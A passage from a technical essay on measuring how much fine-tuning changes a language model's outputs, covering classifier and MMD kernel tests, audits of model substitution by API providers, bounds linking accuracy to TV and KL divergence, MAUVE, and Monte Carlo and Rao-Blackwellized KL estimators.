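
The models that differed only in their starting weights or only in data order became harder to tell apart as training continued to a trillion tokens. Presumably, training on more of the same data moved them towards the same distribution.

The last experiment in their paper is the most useful one for judging a fine-tune. They ran supervised fine-tuning on one pretrained model three times with the same instruction data, changing only the order of the examples. A classifier still identified the right copy 40.3% of the time. Rerunning a fine-tuning recipe thus gives a slightly different model, which suggests an extra control when a second run is feasible. The control is to fine-tune the base model twice with the same recipe and measure how much the two models' outputs differ. If a change to the recipe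 moves the outputs no further than a rerun does, the change probably doesn't matter much.

### Comparing texts without training a classifier

Kernel tests skip the training step. They need a kernel, which is a rule that scores how similar two texts are, and they compare the average similarity within each set to the average similarity across the sets. The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gao and colleagues define in squared form:

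MMD = (average similarity of two base texts) + (average similarity of two tuned texts) − 2 × (average similarity of a base text and a tuned text)

If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages have the same expected value and the total is zero, apart from sampling noise. In the film example, the simplest kernel scores 1 if two words match and 0 if they don't. Two words from the base model match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, two from the tuned model with probability 0.665, and one from each with probability 0.455. The MMD is 0.38 + 0.665 − 2 × 0.455 = 0.135, which is also the sum of the squared differences between the two models' probabilities.

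Exact matching fails on longer texts because two 50-token responses will almost never be identical. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. "The film was good" and "The film was long" match at three of four positions. This kernel is fast and works with few samples, but an extra word at the start of one response shifts everything after it and can remove nearly all the matches. Some pairs of different distributions also have an MMD of exactly zero under this kernel, so the test cannot tell them apart. A kernel that compares all substrings avoids this problem, but it takes much more computation and had less power in their experiments with few samples.

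The p-value again comes from repeated samples of one model or from shuffled labels. Because the test needs no training, it can use every text to compute the statistic. With 10 responses to each of 25 prompts, it always detected when one model replaced another for most pairs among 13 tuned models. The exceptions were close relatives in the Llama family, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which it told apart about three-quarters of the time. The test compared characters because the models split text into tokens differently, and using characters made the task harder.

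Gao and colleagues applied the test to the 31 commercial services. They flagged a service only if its outputs differed from those of Meta's published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Eleven failed. Measured by MMD, one company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

### A less favourable audit

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried both kinds of test on quantized models and got much weaker results. They trained four types of classifier, including LLM2vec, to distinguish each of four tuned models from its 8-bit copy. With 10,000 training texts per version, accuracies ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the range we would expect from random guessing on the roughly 2,000 held-out texts in each comparison.

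The kernel test did little better on the smaller model tested. Its power to detect an 8-bit copy stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, its false-positive rate. It worked better on larger models, but only when most of the responses came from the altered copy. When only a fifth did, its power again fell to about 5%.

These results conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found the same test strong on every alteration they tried except 16-bit precision. The audit got its p-values by shuffling labels, which they warn can reduce the test's power somewhat. But they also report the same overall trends with shuffling, so this may not explain the whole disagreement. Until someone resolves the disagreement, a test that finds no difference should count as evidence of similarity only if it has already detected a known change of similar size on the same prompts.

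In their audit, Cai, Shi and colleagues also complain of false alarms, pointing out that the MMD can be large between two copies of one model when different inference software runs them, even at a reputable provider. The test correctly detects a difference in output distributions in such cases, like the one Price and colleagues found when they ran identical weights on two serving programs, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the weights differ. Someone comparing a base model with a tuned one can avoid this problem by running both on the same software, unless they can reach the tuned model only through a commercial service.

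A classifier and a kernel test may also disagree because they detect different kinds of change. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model name Lyon more often when asked for a French city, and Osaka less often when asked for a Japanese one. A kernel test with many responses to those two prompts can detect both shifts. A classifier trained only on other prompts may score 50%, because the two shifts share no general pattern that it could have learned. But a habit such as opening with "Certainly" appears on almost every prompt, so a classifier can learn it from a thousand prompts with one response each. A kernel test that only compares responses to the same prompt needs at least two responses per prompt from each model to estimate the similarity within each set.

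For comparing a chat model with its base, where fine-tuning affects nearly everything the model writes, the classifier is the better main tool, and its accuracy is easier to interpret than an MMD of 0.03. The MMD kernel test is more useful as a quick first check on a light fine-tune, because it may need only a few hundred responses per model and doesn't require training a classifier.

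## Turning classifier accuracy into a size of change

High held-out accuracy shows that two models write differently, but not how far apart they are. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished Qwen2.5-7B from its tuned version 96.8% of the time, but the KL divergence between the two could have been 3 nats or 3,000. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so ranking a light fine-tune against a full chat recipe requires a measure that keeps rising as the models move apart.

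### What an accuracy guarantees

On an unlimited supply of new texts, no classifier can be more accurate than the ideal judge, whose accuracy is ½ + TV/2. So if a classifier's accuracy there is *a*, TV is at least 2*a* − 1. For 96.8%, that is 0.936. If the 96.8% came from 2,000 independent texts, the margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, so a cautious analyst would use 96.0% and conclude that TV is at least 0.92.

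This is only a lower limit, because a stronger classifier or more training text might raise the accuracy. It also gives a lower limit on KL. Pinsker's inequality, rearranged, makes KL at least 2 × TV², or 1.75 nats here. But since TV never exceeds 1, this formula can't establish a KL above 2 nats however good the classifier is. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality instead:

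KL ≥ ln(1 / (1 − TV²))

The proof uses two sums over all texts. The sum of the larger of T(x) and B(x) is 1 + TV, and the sum of the smaller is 1 − TV, so their product is 1 − TV². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at least the square of Σ√(T(x)B(x)). That square is at least e^(−KL), because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. In the film example, 1 − TV² is 0.91, the square is 0.89 and e^(−KL) is 0.82.

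| True accuracy | TV at least | KL at least (Pinsker) | KL at least (Bretagnolle–Huber) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.28 | 1.02 |
| 96.8% | 0.936 | 1.75 | 2.09 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 1.99 | 5.52 |

These lower limits hold for KL in both directions, because TV is the same either way. A more complicated inequality by Vajda, which Canonne also gives, raises the lower limit for 96.8% accuracy to 2.4 nats.

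Accuracy sets no upper limit on KL. A judge only has to pick the model more likely to write a text, and the choice is the same whether that model is 30 times more likely or a trillion times. Suppose that for half of the tuned model's texts, the base model were e^1000 times less likely than the tuned model to write each one. The best possible accuracy could still be 96.8%, but the tuned-to-base KL would be about 500 nats.

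### Longer texts push accuracy to its ceiling

Suppose a base model uses a certain phrase in 2% of its sentences and the tuned model uses it in 10%. Nothing else differs, and each sentence is independent of the others. A judge who sees one sentence and says "tuned" if the phrase appears is right for 98% of the base model's sentences and 10% of the tuned model's, which averages to 54%. If the judge sees twenty sentences at a time, the phrase is absent from 67% of the base model's texts and present in 88% of the tuned model's, so the same rule is right 77% of the time.

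In still longer texts, the base model often uses the phrase too, so the judge has to count how many sentences contain it. The best rule is to label a text "tuned" when the phrase appears in more than about 5% of its sentences.

| Sentences | Best accuracy | TV | KL (tuned to base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 77% | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 90% | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 96% | 0.93 | 8.4 |
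| 200 | 99% | 0.99 | 16.9 |

The change per sentence is the same in every row. KL grows in proportion to the length, while accuracy and TV flatten out. Suppose a second fine-tune raises the phrase to 20% of sentences. Its KL per sentence is 0.30 nats, about three and a half times the first one's 0.084. On single sentences the judge would score 59% rather than 54%, but on texts of 200 sentences it would score above 99% for both fine-tunes. Long texts therefore make a difference easier to detect, but the accuracies no longer show which fine-tune changed the model more. A real fine-tune also changes hundreds of patterns in the output at once, so accuracy may approach 100% within a paragraph.

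### Reading a density ratio from the classifier

Suppose an ideal classifier is trained on equal numbers of texts from the tuned and base models, and let η be the probability it gives that text x came from the tuned model. By Bayes' rule, the density ratio T(x)/B(x) equals the classifier's odds, η/(1 − η). If the numbers of texts are unequal, the density ratio is the odds multiplied by the number of base texts divided by the number of tuned texts, as Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*.

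The average logarithm of these odds over held-out tuned texts estimates the tuned-to-base KL. In the film example, this gives the correct value, 0.203 nats. Averaging over base texts instead and reversing the sign estimates the base-to-tuned KL.

The estimate depends on how good the classifier's probabilities are. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 come from the tuned model. Calibration prevents overestimates on average, but not underestimates. A classifier that gives every text a probability of 0.5 is calibrated, but its estimate of the KL is zero even if the models differ.

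Overconfidence inflates the estimate. If a classifier doubled all the log-odds in the film example, the estimate would double to 0.41 nats. The Donsker–Varadhan formula, which McAllester and Stratos (2018) analyse in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, corrects for this by subtracting the logarithm of the average odds over base texts. The correction is zero when the odds are exact, because their average is then 1. For the doubled log-odds, it reduces the estimate to 0.09 nats, which is below the true value but still a valid lower limit.

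### Why the estimate fails for very different models

Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018), in *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*, tried the method on a problem where they could also calculate the KL another way. They trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from the list. They then measured how far the distribution of these lists was from a standard bell curve in 50 or 100 dimensions. A slow numerical calculation gave the reference value, and classifiers of several designs gave the estimates:

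| Images | Reference KL | Estimates from most classifiers | Estimate from a classifier with internal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3 | 2.3 to 3.3 | 25,812.8 |
| Celebrity faces | 100.3 | 14.8 to 19.0 | 720,140.9 |

Rosca and colleagues observed that the noise made the classifier more accurate but also more confident. Adding the noise raised the estimate for the digits from about a quarter of the reference value to two thousand times that value. Even adding a fourth layer to a three-layer classifier raised the estimate from 2.3 to 3.3.

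Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) point out in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* that when two distributions are far apart, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate with a poor estimate of the ratio. Raising the probability it gives to a correct answer from 0.999 to 0.999999 multiplies the odds by about a thousand but improves the training score by only 0.001 nats. Finding out which odds are right would take examples of one model producing texts that it writes very rarely and the other writes often, and a finite sample contains hardly any.

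To rule out other explanations, Rhodes and colleagues compared two one-dimensional bell curves, one a million times narrower than the other, using a classifier that could represent their exact ratio with a single adjustable number. With 10,000 samples the estimate was still far off, and each further cut in the error needed several times more data. In their experience, estimates become inaccurate when the KL exceeds about 20 nats. A text of 256 tokens reaches 20 nats at an average of 0.08 nats per token.

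Errors in the estimated ratio can grow with the number of dimensions even when the KL is small. *Bounds on L_p Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2024) reports that, with the KL held at 3 nats, errors grew as the data went from 50 dimensions to 200. In five dimensions, the average error grew only mildly as the KL rose from 1 to 14 nats, but measures that give more weight to large errors grew steeply. A different training objective doesn't solve the problem. *α-Divergence Loss Function for Neural Density Ratio Estimation* (Kitazawa, 2024) introduced one that made training more stable but didn't significantly improve accuracy.

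McAllester and Stratos prove that no method that uses only N samples from a distribution, and assumes nothing about its shape, can reliably guarantee that the KL to it is larger than ln N. Suppose we mix the tuned model's distribution into the base model's, giving it a weight of 1/N. The KL from the tuned model to this altered base model is at most ln N, because the altered model produces every text at least 1/N times as often as the tuned model does. But there is at least a one in four chance that N samples from the altered model include none drawn from the tuned model's share, and then they look exactly like samples from the original base model. A reliable lower bound on the KL has to allow for this possibility. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for N samples from each of the two distributions, the case that applies to the classifier.

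With 16,000 texts per model, as in the sampling plan above, the limit is 9.7 nats. Guaranteeing 25 nats would take about 72 billion texts. An estimate above the limit may still be right, but only if the method's assumptions are right. The limit doesn't apply if you can read the probabilities that both models assign to each text.

### MAUVE

MAUVE is a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two collections of text are, with 1 meaning identical. Pillutla and colleagues designed it to compare generated text with human text, but the calculation works for any two collections:

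1. A language model turns every text into an embedding.
2. A clustering program sorts the pooled embeddings into 500 groups of similar texts.
3. For each model, the program works out the share of its texts in each group, after adding half a text to every count so that no share is zero.
4. It then blends the two sets of shares in many different proportions, and computes the KL from each model's shares to each blend.
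5. It rescales each pair of KLs to values between 0 and 1, plots them as a curve, and takes the area underneath.

Grouping avoids estimating a ratio for every possible text, and blending limits how large the ratios can get. A text can be at most twice as likely under either model as under an even blend of the two, so the KL from either model to the blend can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In the version of the film example where the tuned model never outputs "dreadful", the KL from the base model to the tuned model is infinite, but the KL from the base model to an even blend is 0.075 nats.

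MAUVE achieves this by discarding information. If fine-tuning changed the phrasing of every text without moving any of them to a different group, the score would stay close to 1. MAUVE also leaves little room to rank models that are far apart, because their scores bunch near the bottom of the scale. At the default settings, two models that never share a group score about 0.004 before the half-text adjustment, however different they are. Pillutla and colleagues sampled four sizes of GPT-2 by always choosing the most likely token, which produces very repetitive text, and all four scored between 0.02 and 0.03 against human writing.

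The score also depends on the number of groups, the number of texts and other settings, so it has no fixed meaning. For one GPT-2 model, the half-text adjustment alone raised the score from 0.37 to 0.45, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. Pillutla and colleagues therefore advise using MAUVE only to compare scores calculated in the same way, with at least 1,000 texts per collection, at least 256 tokens per text, and several repeated runs. Here, MAUVE could reasonably be used to rank several tuned models by their similarity to one base model, but a single score of 0.6 for one tuned model would mean very little.

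### Accuracy at several text lengths

We can fix the accuracy and measure how much text a judge needs to reach it. In the phrase example, 90% accuracy takes about 50 sentences for the first fine-tune and about 15 for the second. The ratio of these lengths is 3.3, close to the 3.5 ratio of their KLs per sentence, so the required length shows the relative size of the two changes, which accuracy on long texts did not.

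Canonne works through the classic version of this problem, telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability ½ + ε. The number of tosses needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the bias means it takes about four times as many tosses. When the bias is small, halving it also divides the KL per toss by about four.

Plotting accuracy against text length requires no new samples. The experimenter cuts the existing texts at 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 256 tokens, trains a new classifier at each length, and reports the lengths at which accuracy passes 75% and 90%. If accuracy falls as the texts get longer, the classifier is at fault, because an ideal classifier's accuracy would not fall when it sees more of each text.

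The main difficulty is that fine-tuning doesn't change texts evenly from start to finish. If the tuned model opens most replies with "Certainly", the accuracy curve will pass 75% at the first word and show little about the rest. A second curve that starts later, for example at the 50th token, avoids this problem. It still reflects the effects of what the model wrote earlier, so it doesn't measure the change at each token separately.

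### Deliberately weak classifiers

Another way to stay below the ceiling is to use a classifier that can't exploit every difference. Pillutla and colleagues warn that logistic regression can fail to give meaningful odds on well-separated data, and they avoid this by training a simple linear classifier on embeddings from a network they leave unchanged. With this classifier in place of the clusters, MAUVE ranked their text generators in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.979, where 1 means identical), but it missed a known difference in quality between two sizes of GPT-2.

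A weak classifier's accuracy still gives a valid lower limit on TV, but the ranking of fine-tunes depends on what the classifier can detect. Suppose one fine-tune changes a model's vocabulary and another changes the order in which it presents an argument. A classifier that only counts words will rank the first change as larger, whatever the true distances are. Weak classifiers are safest for comparing variants of one fine-tune, such as runs on different amounts of data, because their changes are likely to be of the same kind.

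### Intermediate checkpoints

Rhodes and colleagues split a large gap into smaller ones. They create a series of distributions that lead gradually from one end to the other, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiply the resulting ratios. On synthetic data, this gave accurate estimates above 30 nats, where a single classifier fails. Their method for discrete data joins part of one sample to part of another, which in text would leave a visible break where the parts meet. But fine-tuning already produces a series of intermediate models, because the developer usually saves the model after each stage of post-training.

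If S is the SFT model, the ratio splits exactly:

ln(T/B) = ln(T/S) + ln(S/B)

Both terms of the tuned-to-base KL must be averaged over the tuned model's texts. In the version of the film example with an SFT stage, the two averages are 0.099 and 0.104 nats, which add up to the correct 0.203. Using the SFT model's own KL from the base as the second term makes the total too small, because that KL is averaged over the SFT model's words.

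This requirement can also make the method fail. The classifier that separates SFT texts from base texts was not trained on the final model's texts, yet the calculation uses its odds on them. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem with two narrow, well-separated bell curves and three steps between them. Each classifier was accurate on its training data but inaccurate on samples from the two ends, so the product was wrong too.

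Srivastava and colleagues solve this by training one classifier to choose among all the distributions at once and taking the difference between its scores for the first and the last. For a fine-tune, the classifier would predict which checkpoint produced each text. The method also requires the intermediate distributions to overlap with both the first and the last. The checkpoints' outputs may not, particularly if SFT alone accounts for most of the change. Saving extra checkpoints early in SFT would help.

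### Mixtures of known proportions

A researcher can also test the whole procedure on differences of known size. If a share w of the texts in a collection comes from the tuned model and the rest from the base model, the collection's TV from the base model is exactly w times the full TV between the two models. This follows from the definition, because each gap in probability shrinks by the factor w. When base and tuned models hardly overlap, so that the full TV is close to 1, the correct answers are:

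| Share from the tuned model | TV from the base model | Best accuracy | KL from the base model to the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 75% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 95% | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 4.61 |

The base texts in the mixture must be sampled separately from those on the other side of the comparison. If an estimator returns 4.5 nats for the last row, it can be trusted up to about that distance on this kind of text, but if it returns 2, its larger estimates are probably too low. The mixtures can also serve as a scale. If a classifier scores close to the best possible on the mixtures and tells a light fine-tune's texts from the base model's with 57% accuracy, the fine-tune is about as distinguishable from the base model as a mixture in which one text in seven came from the full chat model.

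But two fine-tunes with the same total variation distance (TV) from the base model may have changed its outputs in different ways. One may change a few texts completely and leave the others alone, which makes its outputs a mixture, while another gives the model a new habit of phrasing that changes every text slightly. Measuring accuracy at several text lengths distinguishes these cases. With a 20% mixture, accuracy can't rise above 60% at any length, but with a new habit it keeps climbing towards 100% as the texts get longer. If accuracy levels off at 60%, fine-tuning has probably changed how the model responds to some prompts, for example by making it refuse them, and left the rest of its writing mostly unchanged.

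## Estimating KL divergence from the models' own probabilities

If we have the weights of both models, we can compute the density ratio directly from the probabilities they give each text, instead of estimating it with a classifier. This avoids the limits that make classifier estimates fail for very different models. It also nearly eliminates the noise floor, because two identical models give every text the same probability, so every log ratio is zero.

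### The basic procedure

The steps for estimating the tuned-to-base KL are:

1. Sample a response to each prompt from the tuned model, at a temperature of 1 with no cut-offs.
2. Run the prompt and response through the tuned model, and add up the log probabilities it gives to the response's tokens.
3. Do the same with the base model, using exactly the same response tokens.
4. Subtract the base model's total from the tuned model's. The result is the log ratio ln(T/B) for that response.
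5. Average the log ratios over all responses.

Sampling is the only slow step, because a model can score all the tokens of a finished response at once. Both scoring runs should use the same software and numerical precision, even if a faster program generated the responses. Otherwise, the ratio will include small numerical differences like those Price and colleagues found between serving programs.

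This is the simple Monte Carlo estimator. KL is defined as the average log ratio over the tuned model's texts, so the average over a random sample of those texts is unbiased, meaning it equals the true KL on average. Its standard deviation is the standard deviation of a single log ratio divided by the square root of the number of texts sampled.

The log ratio for a single word is a noisy estimate of the KL divergence. In the film example, the log ratios are 0.470 for "good", −0.693 for "long" and −1.386 for "dreadful". Their standard deviation is 0.55, nearly three times the true KL divergence of 0.203, and one draw in five is negative, although KL divergence is never negative. Averaging the log ratios of 100 sampled words reduces the standard deviation to 0.055.

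The same scores also give TV, which is the average of 1 − B/T over the tuned model's responses, with negative values replaced by zero before averaging. In the film example, the value is 0.375 for "good" and zero for the other words, which averages to the correct 0.30. The ideal judge's accuracy is ½ + TV/2, and comparing a trained classifier's accuracy with it shows how far the classifier fell short.

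### Reducing the noise

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed alternatives with less noise, which are now common in RLHF software. One of them uses a control variate, an extra term that has a known average and tends to move in the opposite direction to the noise. Here the term is B/T − 1. Its average over the tuned model's texts is ΣT(B/T − 1) = ΣB − ΣT = 0, so adding it leaves the expected result unchanged:

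ln(T/B) + B/T − 1

When the log ratio is unusually low, B/T is unusually high, so the fluctuations partly cancel. The sum is also never negative, because ln r is at most r − 1 for any positive r.

Schulman's post also describes a simpler estimator, ½(ln(T/B))², which is biased but has low variance.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use another technique, Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its exact average wherever that average can be calculated. At each position in a response, the simple estimator uses only the probabilities of the token that was drawn. The Rao-Blackwellized version uses those of every token in the vocabulary to compute the exact KL between the two next-token distributions:

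Σ T(v | prefix) × ln(T(v | prefix) / B(v | prefix)), summed over all tokens v

It then adds up these KLs along the response and averages over responses. For a given prefix, the log ratio of the drawn token averages to the KL at that prefix, so the new estimator is also unbiased. Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than that of the simple estimator. The estimate also can't be negative, because it adds up KLs, which are never negative.

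The table compares the estimators on a single word from the tuned model:

| Estimator | "good" | "long" | "dreadful" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Monte Carlo | 0.470 | −0.693 | −1.386 | 0.203 | 0.55 |
| With control variate | 0.095 | 0.307 | 1.614 | 0.203 | 0.33 |
| Half the squared log ratio | 0.110 | 0.240 | 0.961 | 0.172 | 0.19 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0 |

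The Rao-Blackwellized estimator has no noise when there is only one word to predict. Some noise remains in longer responses, because the KL at each position depends on the words sampled before it.

The extra arithmetic takes little compute compared with running the models, but storage can be a problem. For a 256-token response and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the full set of probabilities takes about 130 megabytes per model. It is better to compute the sum at each position during scoring and keep only the result.

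### A test on film reviews

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a version of GPT-2 already trained on film reviews. They fine-tuned it with DPO to write positive reviews, using 5,000 training examples and a sentiment classifier to choose the preferred responses. They then took the first two to eight tokens of 512 real reviews as prompts, drew 4,000 continuations of each from the tuned model, and estimated its KL from the starting model. Repeating each estimate on different samples showed how much it varied:

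| Estimator | One response per prompt (nats) | Ten responses per prompt (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Monte Carlo | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Control variate, usual setting | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Control variate, best weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The figures after the ± are standard deviations. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, so the Rao-Blackwellized estimator needs about half as many responses for the same precision. These standard deviations don't include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, because every repetition used the same 512.

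The usual control variate adds B/T − 1 with a weight of 1. It fails here because some reviews, mostly negative, are fairly common from the starting model but almost never come from the tuned model. When the tuned model does write one, B/T is very large. The variance of B/T can be unbounded for some prompts.

Suppose the tuned model in the film example instead gave "good" a probability of 0.85, "long" 0.1499 and "dreadful" 0.0001. The true KL would be 0.35 nats, and "dreadful" would have a B/T of 2,000. In about nine out of ten samples of 1,000 words, "dreadful" would not appear, and the control variate estimate would be about 0.15. A single "dreadful" would raise the estimate above 2. The simple estimator would average 0.35 across such samples, with a standard deviation of only 0.014.

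The same mechanism may explain why the average in the experiment is 6.28 instead of 6.76. The two estimates differ by the average of B/T − 1, so B/T must have averaged about 0.52 over the samples, although its true average is 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability in computing the ratio, but even two million samples could miss most of the texts that bring the average up to 1.

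Choosing the best weight from a pilot sample prevents the failure, but in this experiment it was no better than the simple estimator. Applying the control variate to each token separately, as PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* does, makes extreme ratios less likely, because one token's ratio is usually much closer to 1 than a whole response's. For measurement, however, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator is the better choice when the full next-token probabilities are available.

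Amini and colleagues also found that reward and KL varied less between RLHF runs when they used the Rao-Blackwellized estimator. They then trained 18 models with each of the two estimators, and 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL were trained with the Rao-Blackwellized one.

### Choices that change the answer

Responses from the tuned model give an estimate of only the tuned-to-base KL. Estimating the base-to-tuned KL also requires samples from the base model. These are worth collecting to find out what the tuned model has stopped writing, because the tuned model's samples contain little evidence of that.

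Long responses usually have a larger total KL than short ones, so per-response totals are hard to compare across studies. Dividing by length helps, but there are two ways to do it. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a log ratio of 5 nats, and another has 190 tokens and a log ratio of 15. Dividing the total log ratio by the total length gives 0.10 nats per token, while averaging the two responses' rates gives 0.29. The first method weights every token equally and is the better default. Studies should also report the total per response, because if fine-tuning changes only the opening words, KL per token falls as responses get longer.

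The average describes only the prompts used. As with classifier accuracy, its margin of error should come from resampling whole prompts, and it is better to add prompts than responses per prompt. If log ratios had a standard deviation of 5 nats between prompts and 3.6 nats within a prompt, the estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.27 nats with one response to each of 512 prompts, and 0.65 nats with eight responses to each of 64 prompts.

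As with classifiers, if the two models are given different prompt formats, the comparison includes the effect of the format as well as the training. If the tuned model reliably ends its responses with an end-of-turn marker that the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that one token adds nearly 14 nats to each finished response, twice the KL in the film-review experiment. It is best to report the marker's contribution separately.

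Truncated sampling causes a subtler error when we score the samples with the full probabilities. Suppose we sample the tuned model in the original film example with top-p at 0.9, which removes "dreadful". The average log ratio under the full probabilities is then 0.29 nats, which matches neither the KL between the full distributions (0.20) nor the KL from the truncated distribution to the base model (0.34). With Schulman's control variate, the estimate is 0.13. According to PyTorch's documentation, the estimate is unbiased only when the tokens come from the distribution whose probabilities are used. To estimate the KL from the truncated distribution to the base model, we have to set the excluded tokens' probabilities to zero and rescale the rest before scoring.

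A base model and its fine-tune usually share a vocabulary, though fine-tuning may add a few special tokens. If the tokenizers differ, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator can't be used because the token positions don't line up. The simple estimator still works approximately if we convert the response back to text, split it again with the other model's tokenizer, and compare the two models' total log-probabilities. This ignores the small probability that either model would produce the same text through a different sequence of tokens. Results should then be in nats or bits per byte, because the two models split text into tokens differently.

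### Scoring a fixed set of texts

Sampling takes a lot of computation when there are many models. Comparing every pair of 20 checkpoints in both directions means sampling from all 20 and scoring each set of samples with all 20, which takes 400 scoring runs. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) instead scores one fixed set of texts with every model, so 20 checkpoints need 20 runs and no sampling. A model's log-likelihood vector is the list of log probabilities it gives to the texts. The paper computed these vectors for 1,018 models on 10,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other documents. This took about ten minutes per 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

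For each text x, let d(x) = ln T(x) − ln B(x). The estimate of the KL is half the variance of d over the N texts:

KL ≈ (1/2N) × Σ (d(x) − average d)²

When d is small, half its variance approximates the KL divergence. The reason is easiest to see when the texts come from the base model. The probabilities T(x) add up to 1, so the average of T/B, which is e^d, is exactly 1. For small d, e^d is about 1 + d + d²/2, so the average of d must be about −½ times the average of d². The base-to-tuned KL is minus the average of d, so it is about half the average of d². This is close to half the variance of d, because the average of d is tiny when d is small and subtracting it before squaring makes little difference.

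For the three words, half the variance, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is 0.288 nats. The true KL is 0.250 nats from base to tuned and 0.203 from tuned to base, but the formula gives the same number for both directions. It becomes unreliable when the models are far apart. In the version where the tuned model gives "dreadful" a probability of 0.0001, half the variance is 4.9 nats, while the true KLs are 1.5 and 0.35.

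With real documents, half the variance of the log-probability ratio can overestimate or underestimate the KL divergence. Suppose the base model's texts are half prose and half code, and the tuned model gives the prose the same probability as before but makes each piece of code 60 nats less likely. The base-to-tuned KL is 30 nats, but half the variance is 450. If every text had instead become 60 nats less likely, the KL would be 60 nats and half the variance would be zero.

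### A scale of typical values

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, applied the formula to the same 10,000 passages to find out what counts as a large or small value. They divided the results by the average passage length, 972 bytes, and converted them to bits, each of which is 0.693 nats:

| Comparison | Median (bits per byte) | Mean (bits per byte) |
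|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Same small model trained with different random seeds | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Two models of the same type, such as Llama 3 | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Two models chosen at random from all types | 2.2 | 5.3 |

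The fine-tuning row covers 66 pairs of models whose relationship was recorded on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Its mean is far above its median because a few fine-tunes changed the scores far more than the rest. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* gives 0.010 for one fine-tune of Llama 3 8B and 0.364 for the chat version of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. Some of the "before" models were already tuned, such as Google's Gemma 1.1 7B chat model, so 0.40 is not the typical distance between a base model and a chat model.

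### Why quantization scores as high as fine-tuning

Surprisingly, storing a model's weights in 8 bits changes it as much as fine-tuning does. This may be partly due to the choice of text. Rounding the weights disturbs predictions on every kind of input, including web pages and code. Fine-tuning often targets a narrower kind of text, such as answers to requests, and may leave predictions on ordinary documents mostly intact. Many of the 66 fine-tunes may also have been light.

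The formula itself probably exaggerates the effect of quantization. Its figure of 0.44 bits per byte would amount to about 30 nats over a 100-byte sentence, enough for an ideal judge to tell the copy from the original almost every time. But Cai, Shi and colleagues' classifiers scored close to 50% on responses from 8-bit copies. Those classifiers may have been weak, and they were tested on different models, but they seem unlikely to have missed a difference that large. Kishino and colleagues also estimate the entropy of the passages at roughly 0.71 bits per byte. A copy that needed another 0.44 bits to encode each byte would be badly damaged, and 8-bit copies generally are not.

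The random-seed comparison supports the same conclusion. Two models trained separately from different starting weights were only 0.12 apart, about a quarter of the median distance between a model and its own 8-bit copy. Rounding the weights seems unlikely to change a model's writing more than training it again from scratch, though the two figures are not fully comparable because the seed comparison used much smaller models and left out 300 passages with erratic scores.

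The exaggeration might come from how quantization affects individual passages. Kishino and colleagues compared how 8-bit quantization shifted passages' scores in different models. Within the Llama 2 family, the shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. For models chosen without regard to family, the average was 0.67. Quantization therefore seems to raise or lower the scores of particular passages in a consistent way, as in the example with prose and code, and the formula squares these differences between passages.

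Given these problems, the table is more useful for ranking fine-tunes than for its absolute values. A fine-tune that scores 2 bits per byte has probably changed its model's predictions on documents more than a fine-tune that scores 0.1. A score of 0.40 doesn't establish that a fine-tune is as mild as quantization, or that its true KL is 0.40 bits per byte.

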